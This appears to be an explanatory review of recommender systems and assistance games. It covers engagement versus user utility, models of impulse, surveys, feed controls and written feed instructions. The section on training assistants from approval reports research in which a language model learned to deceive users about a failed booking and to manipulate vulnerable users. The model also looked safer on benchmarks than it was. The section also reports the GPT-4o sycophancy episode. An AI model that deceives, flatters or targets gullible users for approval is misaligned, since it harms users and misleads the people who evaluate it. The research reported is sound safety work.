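| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 | Visits |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 7.5 | 0 | Is indifferent |
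| 0.8 | 9 | −1.5 | Stays away |

The figure of 5/7 comes from a condition that Kleinberg and colleagues derive. When only p varies, the value of p that maximises engagement is

p = 1 − 1 / ((v − 1)/(1 − q) + 1)

which here is 1 − 1/3.5. They prove that her net utility at this point is exactly zero. An operator that kept making its content more moreish would see sessions grow by half, from 5 items to 7.5, and would then lose her altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to going "cold turkey". At p = 0.8, an observed session length of 9 would never appear in the data, because she would not be there.

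Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the operator in this model wants only to maximise the user's utility, but that it sees only how long she stays and takes longer sessions as a sign that she is happier. That inference would be fair if p were zero and only the quality of the content varied. They add that a browser plug-in written by an altruistic outsider to re-rank the feed would have the same problem if it too could observe only behaviour. Replacing the operator's commercial objective with an assistance objective would therefore not be enough, because a system that is properly uncertain about θ can still treat a false user model as certain.

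Including impulse in the user model helps to a limited extent. Suppose a user always continues if her system 2 still wants more, and continues on impulse with probability p if it has had enough. If the recommender starts by treating the two cases as equally likely and she then goes on to another item, the probability that she still wants more rises to 91% when p is 0.1, but only to 56% when p is 0.8. With p that high, the recommender should treat her scrolling as weak evidence that she wants more.

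But the system needs the value of p, and it can't infer this from the length of her sessions. Swapping p and q changes neither L nor the distribution of session lengths. Suppose that each item is worth 4. She gains 14 from an average visit if q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, but only 2 if q = 0.5 and p = 0.8. Her sessions average six items either way, and no amount of data on session length would let the operator distinguish the two cases.

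Engagement can be misleading even when impulse plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, it is either more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the latter when one short video would have been enough. With p = 0, a user consumes five items worth 1.5 each if q = 0.8, for a net utility of 2.5, and ten items worth 1.2 each if q = 0.9, for a net utility of 2. If no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

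Removing everything that appeals to impulse would also be wrong, because what is hard to put down is often good as well. Suppose v rises with p, with v = 1.5 + p, and q is still 0.8. Her net utility then peaks at about 4.0 when p ≈ 0.55, compared with 2.5 at p = 0. Maximising engagement would raise p to 0.87 and lengthen her session to almost 12 items, but bring her utility back to zero.

In an extension of the model, the user has to choose her next item from several previews. Having to choose interrupts system 1, but any of the previews may trigger it again. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, a list of ten has a 65% chance. A longer list therefore gives system 2 better options but makes system 2 less likely to make the choice.

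The model probably understates the harm to some people, because its user foresees exactly how each visit will go. Someone who believes p is 0.5 when it is 0.8 expects to gain 1.5 from each visit but loses 1.5, and she will keep coming until she notices. The model also treats the user as static, although Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habits may play a major role in overuse. It does not cover users who consider what the feed will show them next when they click. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies these users with a similar division, in which system 2 decides whether to engage and system 1 decides for how long.

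### Attempts to separate utility from impulse

Other behaviour might distinguish utility from impulse when behaviour within a session can't. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting visitors as well as minutes. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors suggest that the content has become more moreish, because people are deciding in advance to stay away. Another test is to suggest a break. Someone who still wants more will carry on afterwards, while someone who was staying only on impulse may leave. Autoplay removes a pause instead of adding one. If switching it on lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Each test depends on an assumption about how the design change affects people, and the operator can't get that assumption from the data.

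**Return visits.** Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, make the decision to come back their main evidence. Their idea is that a visit that was useful makes someone more likely to return for a long time, while one that was merely gripping has an effect that soon wears off. In their model, the rate at which a user arrives at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ a₁d₁ · exp(−d₁(t − t′)) + a₂d₂ · exp(−d₂(t − t′)) ], summed over her past visits t′

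Here μ is her baseline rate of visiting. Each past visit is expected to set off a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through utility. These numbers depend on how well the items she saw matched two separate profiles, one of what grips her and one of what is useful to her. The two effects fade at rates d₁ and d₂, and in the model, the impulsive effect always fades faster.

Suppose that a visit sets off 0.3 extra visits through impulse and 0.3 through utility, and that these effects fade at rates of 2 and 0.1 a day respectively. Straight after the visit, impulse adds 0.6 visits a day to her rate and utility adds 0.03. Three days later, impulse adds about 0.0015 and utility 0.022, so nearly all of the remaining effect comes from utility. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, records of visits are enough to recover both profiles. The recommender can then rank items by the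 utility profile alone. On synthetic data, this gave users much more utility than a recommender that maximised engagement.

The result depends on impulse fading quickly. That may be true of clickbait, but not of gambling, which can bring a person back every week for years. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, and their method would presumably count an addict's visits as evidence of utility. It could also undervalue a service that solves a problem for good, such as a site where someone finds a flat and then has no reason to return. Since the synthetic users followed the model's own assumptions, the test shows that the calculation works but not that real people behave this way.

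**Ratings set against choices.** Anwar and colleagues give every item two values for each user, its enrichment and its temptation. When she chooses, she picks the option with the highest score:

score = λ · enrichment + (1 − λ) · temptation

When a user rates an item afterwards, the same formula applies with a larger λ, because people reflect more when rating than when choosing. An item that she often picks and then rates poorly must therefore be highly tempting. Her options always include something outside the platform, such as another app, sleep or work.

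With λ = 0.4 and invented values, the model explains the news that nobody opens:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious article | 5 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Documentary | 4 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Celebrity clip | 1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |

If the recommender offers only the article, she goes to the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it offers the documentary, she watches it and gets 4. If it offers both the documentary and the clip, she picks the clip and gets 1. So the system should recommend whatever leads to the most enrichment after she chooses, which can mean offering fewer items. A list with nothing tempting on it may be best for a student with an exam the next day. Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing recommendations this way, one round at a time, is optimal if the system knows everything except which outside option the user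 has at that moment.

Anwar and colleagues report that their method consistently beat recommenders that ignore temptation, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The ratings contain no independent record of how much a film enriched anyone, so the MovieLens test relies on a model to define success. The assumption about λ also looks weak for the person who asks for serious news. If she rates articles highly because she would like to be someone who enjoys them, her ratings will overstate what she gets from them. Anwar and colleagues expect their results to apply more to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, than to social feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same.

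*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) simulates compulsive social media use. Each simulated user combines a habitual part, which repeats whatever was rewarded before, with a planning part, which looks ahead. The user can do something healthy, wait, or go on social media, where a short session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one with bad after-effects. The recommender has two modules. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses a point when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use.

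Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender pursued only engagement, users who found most content addictive usually became addicted, those who found little of it addictive drifted away, and hardly anyone settled into moderate use. Adding the opposing module produced more moderate use, but over time many users left entirely. Results were best when both modules learned from every interaction, which substantially reduced addiction among all types of user and kept moderate use stable. This result held with 16 kinds of content instead of four, although some addiction persisted under difficult conditions.

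The second module's designers decided that long sessions are bad and built a world in which that is true, so the module doesn't learn what anyone wants. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, it penalises length whether the length comes from p or from q. Someone ill in bed who wants to watch films all day would get the same push to stop as someone who can't stop. The module may still be a reasonable safeguard for an operator that cannot tell the two apart, but it replaces the user's judgement with the designers'.

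### Whether the deliberate self is the real one

All these methods prioritise the preferences of the part of the person that plans and reflects. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this is a choice. They note that one could credit a person with two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they treat those of system 2 as the "actual" ones. In their model, whether a visit is worthwhile can depend on that choice. At p = 0.8, the visit is worth −1.5 to the user because system 2 gets nothing from the last four items. If system 1's enjoyment of those items also counted, at 0.5 each, the visit would be worth +0.5 and she would be right to go.

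*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences come in layers that differ in time horizon and abstraction, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. (It also raises a separate difficulty, that interacting with a system helps to form preferences.) Reflection is not always wiser than impulse. A person with an eating disorder may plan carefully to eat less, and the impulse to eat may be what keeps her alive. Someone who resolves every morning to watch lectures instead of comedy may be repeating what her parents expect of her. A system that always favoured the resolution would be choosing a side without evidence about why the person was conflicted.

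The objection is correct, but it is not a reason to rank by engagement, which also favours one side, usually impulse. The operator could let the user choose between impulse and reflection. She will presumably choose in a reflective moment, so this is not neutral either, but she could choose indulgence for a week's holiday and discipline before an exam. There is also a practical reason to favour reflection when the evidence is unclear. She can restart a feed with a tap if it wrongly stops at eleven, but she may not be able to stop if it wrongly carries on, which is the problem the model describes.

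### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences of any kind, and they name Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game among the approaches they oppose. A preference ranks one option above another without recording why, so it gives little guidance about new options. In their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values when they need to decide. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which the person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against one another as far as she can, and then acts.

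Sometimes people can't weigh one outcome against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. A single reward number can't represent this, because it makes every outcome better than, worse than or equal to every other. Assistance games rely on such a number, so a system that mistook her hesitation for ordinary uncertainty about θ might keep looking for a preference she doesn't have.

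Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that revealed preferences bundle a person's values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads, and that a ranking of options can't separate them. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or is giving in to pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what may count as a value and record how values support one another. They consider plain text too loose for this purpose. An assistant told to "be helpful" could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers, and the instruction alone doesn't determine which is right.

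One method represents values as the things a person pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first said that it should tell her not to, as the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience, and to how the choice related to her own faith. Participants then judged which values were wiser to follow in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. This is encouraging for collective decisions about an assistant's behaviour, but the study didn't test whether a feed or an assistant that used such values would serve one person better from day to day.

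A defender of preferences as the target has several replies. Much of the criticism applies to revealed preferences, and an assistance game doesn't have to equate what a person wants with what she does. The user model can include impulse, habit and limited attention, for example through resource rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend. θ could also hold the weights a person gives to honesty, beauty or health, with each value as a feature of the outcome, rather than just a list of rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this but think it insufficient, partly because it still assumes that values can always be traded off, and partly because judging whether an action was helpful takes more than measuring a feature. The defender could score each outcome with several numbers, or a range, instead of a single number, and have the assistant hand the decision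 back to the person when they conflict. This would be a real change to the game, since its players would no longer maximise one shared reward, but most of its structure could remain.

The charge of bundling is harder to answer. Economists and philosophers have tried to refine preferences by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction, correcting for bias and missing information, or asking which preferences a person wants to have. Edelman and colleagues reply that every such refinement needs a standard from outside the preferences themselves, because somebody has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice and how much information is enough. This seems right, and it also applies to considered preferences, which depend on a view of what good reflection is.

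But thick models need an outside standard too. Edelman and colleagues want them to separate what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions, and somebody has to draw that line. Their approach at least draws it in the open, where people can dispute it. However, they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, whereas researchers already know how to learn and optimise preferences. A considered preference with a better user model is probably good enough for a recommender choosing tonight's videos. The case for recording reasons is stronger for an assistant that advises on a career or a moral decision, where the same choice can come from ambition or from fear.

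Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have a general-purpose assistant follow the ideal of a good assistant rather than preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on this standard for the role. Such a standard could clearly forbid offering bets to the person avoiding gambling if she has asked the assistant not to, whatever it has inferred from her clicks. For the reader who asks for news and never opens it, the standard would require the assistant to help with what she is trying to do, but the assistant would still have to find out what that is.

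## Surveys, controls and written instructions

A platform can also ask people what they want. It can show a question under a video, offer a button for seeing less of something, or let users describe the feed they want in their own words. Large platforms have used surveys and buttons for years, and some have announced controls that let users choose topics or write instructions.

### From a few answers to every user

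To bring a survey into an ordinary ranker, an operator adds a term to the weighted sum:

score = Σ wₖ · pₖ + wₛ · s

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, such as a like, and wₖ is its weight. The new quantity s is the predicted probability that this user would rate this item highly if asked, and wₛ is its weight.

In an example with invented numbers, a like has a weight of 1 and watching to the end has a weight of 2. A user has a 10% chance of liking a prank video and an 80% chance of finishing it, which gives a score of 1.7. A pottery video, with chances of 8% and 50%, scores 1.08. If surveyed, she would have a 70% chance of giving the pottery video a good rating and a 30% chance of giving the prank video one. Adding these predictions to the scores moves the pottery video ahead only if wₛ, the weight on a good survey rating, is above 1.55, or just over one and a half times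 the weight of a like.

Few users answer surveys, so the ranker has to predict what the others would say. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works in a feed of short videos. Each day the app picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta converts the thousands of daily answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. The model's inputs include the main ranker's predictions of likes, viewing time and so on. Since the ranker makes those predictions for every user and candidate video, the small model can predict a survey answer for all of them, including users who have never seen the survey. The ranker then modestly boosts videos with a high predicted answer and moves down those with a low one.

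The survey model predicted 71.5% of answers correctly, compared with 59.5% for Meta's previous rule of thumb. More than a third of the videos the model marked as matches were not matches, and it missed about a third of the real ones. These figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos counted as matches, so answering "no match" every time would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule.

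In a live test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are the company's own figures, and the ratings apparently came from the same survey whose answers the model learned to predict. A question the model had not trained on, such as whether people were glad the next day that they had watched, would be a stronger test.

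Other platforms have also found such predictions difficult. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Several platforms had found that the same model worked better for some users or topics than for others.

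The problem arises partly because the model's inputs are largely records of behaviour. If two viewers have the same record, the model predicts the same survey answer for both, even if one enjoyed the videos and the other couldn't stop watching. A survey term can correct how the system interprets a behaviour on average, but it is less able to correct how the system interprets one person's behaviour.

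The people who answer may also be unusual. A small fraction of users produces most likes and button presses. Showing the survey at random avoids relying on that group, but users still choose whether to respond. Operators can give more weight to answers from groups that respond less, such as a particular age group or people who rarely open the app, but this corrects only for differences the operator has recorded. If people who feel bad about how long they have been watching tend to dismiss the survey, the answers will be too favourable in every age group.

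Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a use for surveys that needs fewer answers. An operator could check whether people report being happier after longer sessions. If they do, the content is more like the salad than the potato chips, and the operator can rely on its much larger record of behaviour. If they don't, the operator has reason to distrust that record. The survey would supply some of the information about impulse that session lengths alone can't.

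### Who chooses the question

Survey answers depend on wording. Participants in the workshop had often seen answers differ significantly between questions about whether a post made someone angry and questions about whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get ratings below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube has used a five-option scale on which "good" was the second-lowest option and "absolutely outstanding" was the highest.

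In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users of a large platform whether a video matched their interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers. Answers about coming back had a correlation of 0.58 with answers about interests and 0.63 with answers about time. For subjects such as learning and DIY, coming back correlated more strongly with time well spent (0.69) than with interests (0.55). For celebrities and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interests (0.65) than with time well spent (0.51). A ranker trained on one of these questions would therefore promote somewhat different videos from a ranker trained on another, so whoever picks the question partly decides what counts as what the user wants.

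Bakhshi and colleagues prefer the question about coming back because it best predicted whether people used the platform the next day. That is a sensible choice for an operator, but someone trying to stay away from betting clips might honestly answer "very likely", and the ranker would count that as positive feedback.

An operator can also choose a question for the answers it will produce. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial ranking change. They cite a claim by former Facebook employees that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Answers to a question picked this way are poor independent evidence that users wanted those posts demoted, though the company may have had good reasons to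 demote them.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. A company can include survey answers in its ranking formula without making them its goal. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the quantities in the formula from the results a company uses to judge it, such as revenue or the number of daily users. Meta, for example, reports that each use of its survey model increased retention, the rate at which people keep using the service.

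Judging a change by retention can still help users, especially if the operator is patient. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and increased after three months. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. These results suggest that an operator has more reason to care about quality when it looks further ahead. Its interests can still conflict with those of users, because people who can't stop using a service also keep coming back.

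### Using a button to define value

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, replace the hand-set weights with a calculation. Whether a user values an item is a hidden variable V, which is either 1 or 0, and the ranker scores items by

P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the item)

This is close to how an assistance game treats behaviour, but the user model is the same for everyone, and V concerns one item rather than everything θ covers.

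Nobody observes V, so data cannot show directly how often people reply to things they value. The designer has to pick one behaviour, called the anchor, and assume how it relates to V. Milli and colleagues applied the method to Twitter's notifications, which users could dismiss with a "See less often" button. They assumed that users never press this button on a notification they value.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the anchor helps the designer interpret other behaviour. Suppose users press the button on 1% of notifications, and the designer assumes that they value half of all notifications and never press the button on those. Users then press it on 2% of the notifications they don't value. Suppose also that they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to. About a tenth of these notifications are then unwanted, so a reply implies a 90% probability that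 the user valued the notification.

This works only if replying doesn't itself change how likely people are to press the button on something unwanted. Clicking does change it, because people often had to open a notification before they could tell that they didn't want it. When Milli and colleagues ignored this effect, a click lowered the probability of value from 50% to 32%. When they included it, a click raised the probability to 65%, watching a video raised it to 77%, replying to 93%, and lingering for more than 12 seconds to 95%. In their model, a long stay in the app was also strong evidence of value if the notification had brought the user there (91%), but not if she was already using the app (64%), a difference that a weighted sum of reactions can't represent.

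The method makes three formal assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else the user has done, the chance of a press depends on whether she values the item.
- Pressing the button doesn't cause any of the other recorded behaviour.
- Once someone has pressed it, knowing whether she had clicked first says nothing more about value.

To link clicks to presses, Milli and colleagues also had to assume that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. They compared the two groups and treated more clicks on the algorithm's choices as evidence that clicking goes with value. But an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more of them whether or not people value what it sends. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the method as suitable only for a rough estimate.

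The anchor is the larger problem. People press "See less often" when something annoys them. The viewer still up past midnight has little reason to press such a button on the video keeping her up, so the model would treat her continued watching as a sign of value. Another user may like an author but press the button because the notifications come too often. V therefore measures something closer to "unlikely to draw a complaint" than to a considered preference. Milli and colleagues accept that the designer's choice of anchor helps define value. They rejected favourites as an anchor because people also use them to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. They checked that the model's inferences looked reasonable but did not compare them with what users said they valued, which is one of the further tests they propose.

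### Users who try to steer the feed

Many people know that a feed learns from what they do, and adjust their behavior because of it. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 users of the social network Bluesky a feed that ignored their likes and replies. One was relieved to like posts without worrying about how this would affect future recommendations. Another was happy with ordinary feeds and credited their own self-control over what they clicked.

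Cen, Ilyas and Madry (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation*, define trust by whether this kind of caution benefits the user. A user behaves truthfully if she does what is best for her right now, given what the platform shows her. She trusts the platform if behaving truthfully is also her best long-term strategy. Someone who enjoys a song but doesn't "like" it, because she fears the platform will then play only that singer, does not trust the platform in this sense.

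In one case, a user wants to hide a personal trait, so she skips anything that might reveal it. This protects her privacy but misleads the platform about her tastes, and all her recommendations get worse. The platform could restore trust by showing her only items that reveal nothing about the trait, but it would then never learn the trait.

In the second case, a user wants pure comedies in one mood and pure dramas in another, but the platform models her as having a single taste. It may drift towards one kind of film, in which case her best strategy is to open it only when she is in the mood for that kind. Or it may average the two and recommend films that are half comedy and half drama, which she never wants. If she can tell the platform her mood, and it learns a separate taste for each mood, her best strategy is to behave truthfully, and the platform no longer wastes recommendations on the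 wrong mood. Cen and colleagues offer no data, but in their example more clicks would not reveal the user's current mood, even to a platform that had learned both tastes.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how far ahead a user has to look before steering the algorithm is worthwhile. In one of its examples, a user wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. She commits to a rule for how often she will accept each kind of music, but how long she then listens depends on impulse. The algorithm is assumed to know the rule each type of user follows. It estimates which type she is, updates that estimate after each response, and chooses music to maximize her listening time.

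Suppose the singer keeps the user listening for 20 minutes and calm music keeps her listening for 10. If she accepts the singer less than half the time, calm music produces more listening on average. When enough users are like her, the threat of refusal alone makes the algorithm start with calm music. But if most users want the singer, the algorithm starts with the singer, and the user has to refuse a song she would have enjoyed to show that she is different.

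Let calm music be worth 5 to her and the singer 4. Refusing costs her 4 once, and gains her 1 on each later item, so she needs four more items to break even. In general, she refuses only if her effective horizon, roughly the number of items over which she plans, is longer than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the value of the item she really wants and r(a) is the value of the tempting one. Here the critical horizon is five items. If the singer were worth only 1 to her, it would be 1.25, and at 4.5 it would be ten. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good, although each failure then costs her less. If she looks less far ahead than the critical horizon, she accepts everything and the algorithm keeps playing the singer.

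Suppose she now has a button that shows disinterest, and the effort of pressing it is equivalent to losing 0.5. She can press it and still accept the singer just under half the time, which is worth almost 2 to her. She then loses about 2.5 on the first item instead of 4, and the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. It would fall further if pressing the button took less effort, to about 3 if it took almost none. The button helps because she can reveal what she wants without giving up all the music she would otherwise have to refuse.

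The result assumes that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the algorithm can already predict how each type of user behaves. Real users and platforms have to learn these things. The model also shows that a system can estimate a user's type without having an assistance objective. This algorithm uses its estimate to keep her listening. With an assistance objective, it would play calm music once it had enough evidence of her type. She might still have to tell it what she wanted, but she wouldn't have to make playing other music unprofitable.

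### Controls and written feeds

A control lets a user influence the ranking directly, for example by following an account, muting a word, choosing topics or asking to see less of something. Meta (2026) mentions "Interested" and "Not interested" among its tools for tailoring what people see. El Malki and colleagues report that Instagram and Threads, both owned by Meta, have announced finer control over topics, and that Elon Musk has promised to let X users adjust their feeds by asking the platform's chatbot, Grok. These announcements don't show whether the controls work well or how many people use them.

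Few people used earlier controls. Most of the platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that only a few per cent of users used any control other than following. This does not show that people are content with what they get, because use also depends heavily on defaults and on how controls are presented. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to switch this on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. One platform had increased use of its controls up to tenfold with prompts and more visible buttons.

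Users also find it hard to tell whether a control works. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* cites research in which controls that did nothing made people more satisfied, and other research in which people didn't notice large effects from controls that worked. Facebook found a benefit that didn't depend on users' impressions of the control. When it used dismissals of posts to predict what people would dislike, and ranked accordingly, ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%. Such predictions can improve the feed even when dismissals are rare, including for people who never dismiss a post.

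Written instructions can express more than a button can. In Bonsai, a user describes the feed she wants, and a language model turns her description into a list of sources and a list of what to include and exclude. The system collects posts from those sources, and a language model scores how well each one matches what she asked for. The system then ranks the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, using weights she sets. She can also edit the sources and the lists of what to include and exclude. One participant asked for college basketball and another for "experimental / AI films". Of the 36 feeds participants built, 15 included instructions to filter something out.

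Seven annotators compared posts from 14 of the Bonsai feeds with the users' written instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant or better and 16% not relevant, and said that 7% should have been excluded. These ratings measure how well Bonsai followed the instructions, but not whether the instructions described what the users wanted.

Of the 15 participants, four put in considerable effort and thought it worthwhile, five made small changes to a feed they found good enough, and six were disappointed by their first feed and either stopped using it or built another. Several found it hard to put their wishes into words, including one who wanted posts that matched a particular sense of humour. Another wanted to see less of a conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. One participant remarked, "I'm very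 lazy and I want to be more in control", and some asked for a mixture of instructions and learning from behaviour.

El Malki and colleagues conclude that such feeds are feasible and can strengthen people's sense of control. The evidence for any stronger claim is thin, because the participants were mostly academics who used the system for about 11 days and compared it with Bluesky's fairly weak standard feeds. Running a language model on every post would be too slow and expensive for a large platform without major changes. Still, a written description may be a good starting point for a belief about θ, which the system could then refine from behaviour, as the participants who wanted a mixture suggested.

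### Commands and evidence

A system can treat an instruction as a command or as evidence. If a user writes "no politics" and the system takes this as a command, it removes political posts regardless of what it believes about her. If it takes the words as evidence, it updates its belief about θ, as it would after any other action she takes.

Suppose a system estimates from a user's clicks that there is an 80% chance she wants political posts. She then writes "no politics". The system assumes that someone who wanted political posts would write this with a probability of 10%, perhaps after a bad day, and that someone who didn't would write it with a probability of 90%, so its estimate falls to 31%. Then a political post gets through and she clicks on it. If the system assumes that such a click is twice as likely from someone who wants political posts, its estimate rises to 47%. A second click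 raises it to 64%, so the system again treats her as more likely than not to want political posts, despite her written request.

A user model that allowed for impulsive clicks could prevent this, but an operator can't reliably tell from behaviour alone which clicks are impulsive. An explicit instruction protects the user when the operator misjudges her clicks. That is a strong reason to let only another instruction from her, never her clicks, cancel a request to exclude something.

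Written instructions and buttons rarely match exactly what a person means. One of Bonsai's participants had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw political posts. A user who asks for "no politics" may or may not want to hide posts about a vote to close her children's school. The system should therefore treat her wording, and her reaction to borderline posts, as evidence of what the request covers. It can ask her about the school vote, but it has no reason to ask again about party politics.

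Existing controls often follow neither approach. Social Media Today quotes Meta's explanation that choosing "Show Less" on a reel temporarily lowers a ranking score. The user's choice is therefore not a lasting command, and the fixed penalty is not an estimate of what she wants. Two participants in the Bonsai study complained that they had told X or Bluesky to show less of something and kept seeing it.

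A platform may also treat one person's use of a button as evidence of what other people want, as the Twitter model did. This gives people a reason to misuse the button. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some users report or block posts to push them down in other people's feeds, and some platforms limit how much such signals count. A platform can avoid most of this problem by obeying a mute fully in the feed of the person who set it and giving it little weight in other people's feeds.

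Requests to see more of something are harder to handle than requests to see less. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* asks whether a platform that can infer an eating disorder may, or even must, refuse someone's request for dieting videos if research shows that such videos harm people like her. Obeying a request to see less usually means she misses a few posts she would have liked, whereas obeying this one could make her ill. But the inference might be wrong, and a platform that can overrule users for their own good can also overrule them for other reasons. If the platform refuses, it should at least tell her, so that she can object.

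## Training an assistant that does not know the user's goal

A feed mostly shows users things that other people made, but a personal assistant also reports on its own work, and the user often has little else to judge that work by. This makes training on approval risky, because the assistant can earn approval by improving the report instead of the work.

### What approval teaches

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. They then retrained it over several rounds on the reactions of simulated users. Each round made responses more likely if they earned a thumbs-up and less likely if they earned a thumbs-down.

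In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to react badly when told about the error, and the assistant learned not to mention it. Instead, it claimed the booking had gone through, kept asking for details as though nothing had happened, or tried to discourage the user from taking the trip.

In another setting, users describe a temptation such as drug use. When all of them rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to provide it. Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of users reward it, and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the 2% and gave everyone else suitable advice. An assistance objective also requires the assistant to infer what kind of person the user is, and here the model learned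 to use that ability to find the people whose approval was easiest to win.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful encouragement. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so the model looked safer than it was.

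No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic. They argue that the result would hold even if only a small minority of real users responded as the simulated ones did. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. A paid rater is probably harder to exploit than a user, because the model usually has no information about the individual rater.

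A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that reward the model in training. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, and started to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. In its first statement, copied to a forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

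OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so the episode is not a clean experiment. But it shows why approval is a poor check on a model trained for approval. The trial users' reactions measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so they were unlikely to reveal what was wrong with it.

An assistant with an assistance objective would treat a thumbs-up as evidence that its answer was useful. It would have a reason not to flatter, because flattery gets more approval but makes that approval less informative. In an invented example, an answer is equally likely to be useful or useless to the user. If it is plainly worded, she gives it a thumbs-up 60% of the time when it is useful and 20% of the time when it isn't, so a thumbs-up raises the probability that it was useful to 75%. If it is full of compliments, she gives it a thumbs-up 80% of the time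 when it is useful and 70% of the time when it isn't, so a thumbs-up raises the probability only to 53%.

Laidlaw and colleagues also fault RLHF for rating responses one at a time, which gives an assistant no reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants. They see a similar fault in code-completion programs, which predict what the programmer would have typed next even though they might help more by doing a different part of the job.

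### The house and the hidden plan

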